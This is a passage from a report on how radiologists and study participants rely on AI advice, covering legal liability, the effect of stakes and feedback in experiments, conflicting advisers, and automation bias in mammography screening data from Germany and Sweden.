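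These results give radiologists a reason to accept an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. Following a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary test for the patient, but a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning could be sued. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists have reason to go along with an AI because contradicting it and being wrong can count heavily against them.

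The incentive is weaker when the AI says that a scan is clear. A radiologist who reports something suspicious despite the all-clear runs little risk of missing a diagnosis. But mock jurors put slightly less blame on a radiologist who saw nothing and agreed with a faulty all-clear than on one who had no AI, and considerably less if they knew the error rate. Liability may therefore make radiologists follow more of an AI's warnings while giving them slightly less reason to look hard at the scans it clears. The study did not include radiologists, so it is unknown whether liability changes how they read scans.

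If liability matters, its effect should vary between countries. Swedish patients can claim compensation through a no-fault insurance scheme, so Swedish radiologists have less to fear from a lawsuit than American ones. That may be one reason the Swedish radiologists dismissed so many of the AI's flags in their discussions.

The same team found that how radiologists use the AI also affects blame. In a second experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

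Reading images both before and after seeing the AI's advice can protect a radiologist in court but may not protect the patient. In the simulation by Pesapane and colleagues, wrong advice was about as likely to mislead radiologists who had already made their own reading as those who had not. Reading twice also takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI itself has missed the problem.

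### High stakes with immediate feedback

Hospitals don't assign stakes at random, so none of this shows how higher stakes by themselves would affect the use of advice. The most careful laboratory test is in Introzzi's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged which way most of them were heading. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned immediately whether it was right. An answer counted as right if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction.

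At high stakes, a right final answer earned €20 and a wrong one lost €10. At low stakes, the amounts were €1 and €0.50. Participants received the average over all the trials at each level, so in the second experiment, which had 78 trials at each level, a right answer instead of a wrong one was worth about 38 cents at high stakes and 2 cents at low stakes. These amounts are close to the 50-cent and 1-cent bonuses in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where the higher bonus reduced overreliance.

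The stakes changed from trial to trial in the first experiment (44 people) and stayed the same for long blocks in the second (55 people). "Influence" in the table is how far people moved from their first answer toward the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two answers.

| | Mixed trials, low stakes | Mixed trials, high stakes | Blocks, low stakes | Blocks, high stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
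| Influence | 41.2% | 41.6% | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Final accuracy | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.1% | 55.3% |
| Time for final answer | 3.56 s | 4.31 s | 3.51 s | 3.68 s |

In both experiments, people took significantly longer when the stakes were higher, but neither their use of the advice nor their accuracy changed significantly. In the first experiment, they were also slightly less confident at high stakes. The results were much the same in Johnson's bone-disease experiment, except that higher stakes also increased overreliance.

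Introzzi also compared each answer with the best possible use of the information on the screen. Neither experiment alone showed a significant effect of stakes on this measure. With both combined, high stakes brought people closer to the ideal, from about 0.67 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much.

A more accurate adviser made far more difference than higher stakes. In the first experiment, people got 44.5% of their final answers right when the adviser was as accurate as they were, and the same people got 55.4% right when it was 20 percentage points more accurate.

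These results help separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, where the same people received both. Introzzi's participants got feedback at both stake levels, so only the money differed, and it did not improve their accuracy. Feedback may therefore explain much of the improvement in the puzzle experiment. But Introzzi's participants learned the stakes only after the dots had disappeared, so they could not look again, whereas puzzles, mazes and mammograms stay on the screen. The experiment is strong evidence that more motivation doesn't help people who have nothing left to check, but it is weak evidence about whether motivation helps when people can still check.

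### Conflicting advisers under risk

Very few experiments have varied the stakes while people received conflicting advice. *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2012) describes an early one. Participants chose a route for a simulated military convoy, with a recommendation from a human aid and information from an automated tool. When the risk of attack was higher, they relied less on the human aid, which implies that they relied more on the automation, although they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each.

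*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) extended the experiment, and its results suggest the opposite. In the study, 126 people received conflicting advice from a human and an automated tool about the safest convoy route. They trusted the human more as perceived risk rose and the automation less as their workload rose.

The two findings may not contradict each other, because Lyons and Stokes's result is about what people did and Pearson and colleagues' is about what people said they trusted. A shift from one adviser to the other reduces errors only if people move toward the one who is right, and neither result shows whether higher risk made people better at choosing between good and bad advice.

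In an X-ray screening task, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*) also gave participants simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another human. Participants relied too little on both. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a second opinion makes people reject more correct advice, though Merritt and colleagues did not vary the stakes.

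Nobody seems to have varied both the stakes and the presence of a conflicting correct recommendation in one experiment while measuring acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. We therefore don't know whether higher stakes would make people examine a conflict more carefully or just follow whichever source they already preferred.

### When the AI is almost always right

In screening, an AI's warnings are often false alarms, but its normal results are almost always right. In the German program, the AI tagged 262,055 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of those women, about one in 5,800. The true number of missed cancers must be higher, because the radiologists will have missed some too. Even so, a radiologist could read thousands of mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal without finding a cancer.

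On the cost-benefit account, people have much less reason to check an AI that is rarely wrong. If a check is just worth the effort when the AI is wrong on one case in four, the stakes would have to be more than 1,400 times as high to justify the same effort when it is wrong on one in 5,800. A missed cancer may well be that serious, but nothing in a radiologist's daily experience is a reminder of that.

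Some evidence suggests that radiologists look less carefully when an AI finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment published in July 2026 that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, they looked at the images less, and the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The test set contained 14 such cases, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, so the median reader found 10 of these cancers without the AI and 5 or 6 with it.

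That is a large effect, but the experiment can't reliably show how large it would be in real work. The AI missed a cancer on 14 of 60 mammograms and raised a false alarm on another 14. Radiologists who noticed so many errors had good reason to stay alert, so overreliance could be worse when errors are rare. All the radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their readings, which could have made them less careful than usual.

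Radiologists also flag more examinations when a test contains many cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, they flagged 59% of the examinations in a list with many cancers, compared with 34% in the original screening. People search harder when they expect to find cancer. Test sets like those in the simulations therefore probably make radiologists more suspicious of an AI's all-clear than they are in ordinary work.

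The German figures allow a rough check under real conditions, because radiologists read some of the mammograms without AI support, and the AI's tags for those mammograms, which were hidden from them, are known.

| Mammograms the AI tagged as normal | Radiologist saw the AI's result | Radiologist did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
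| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists who saw the "normal" tag sent just as many of these mammograms for discussion, so they had not simply stopped questioning the AI. Yet they found fewer cancers among them, possibly because they looked less carefully and flagged the wrong mammograms more often. But the comparison includes only 45 cancers, and a difference this large could just about be due to chance. The radiologists' reading habits also put a larger share of normal-tagged mammograms in the group read with AI, so the two groups were not alike.

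An organization can reduce the number of faulty all-clears by setting the AI to clear fewer mammograms. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on how incorrect AI prompts affect experienced screening readers, recommends choosing the AI's threshold with these errors in mind. Clearing fewer mammograms also causes more false alarms, and the Swedish radiologists already dismissed 95% of the flags that only the AI raised.
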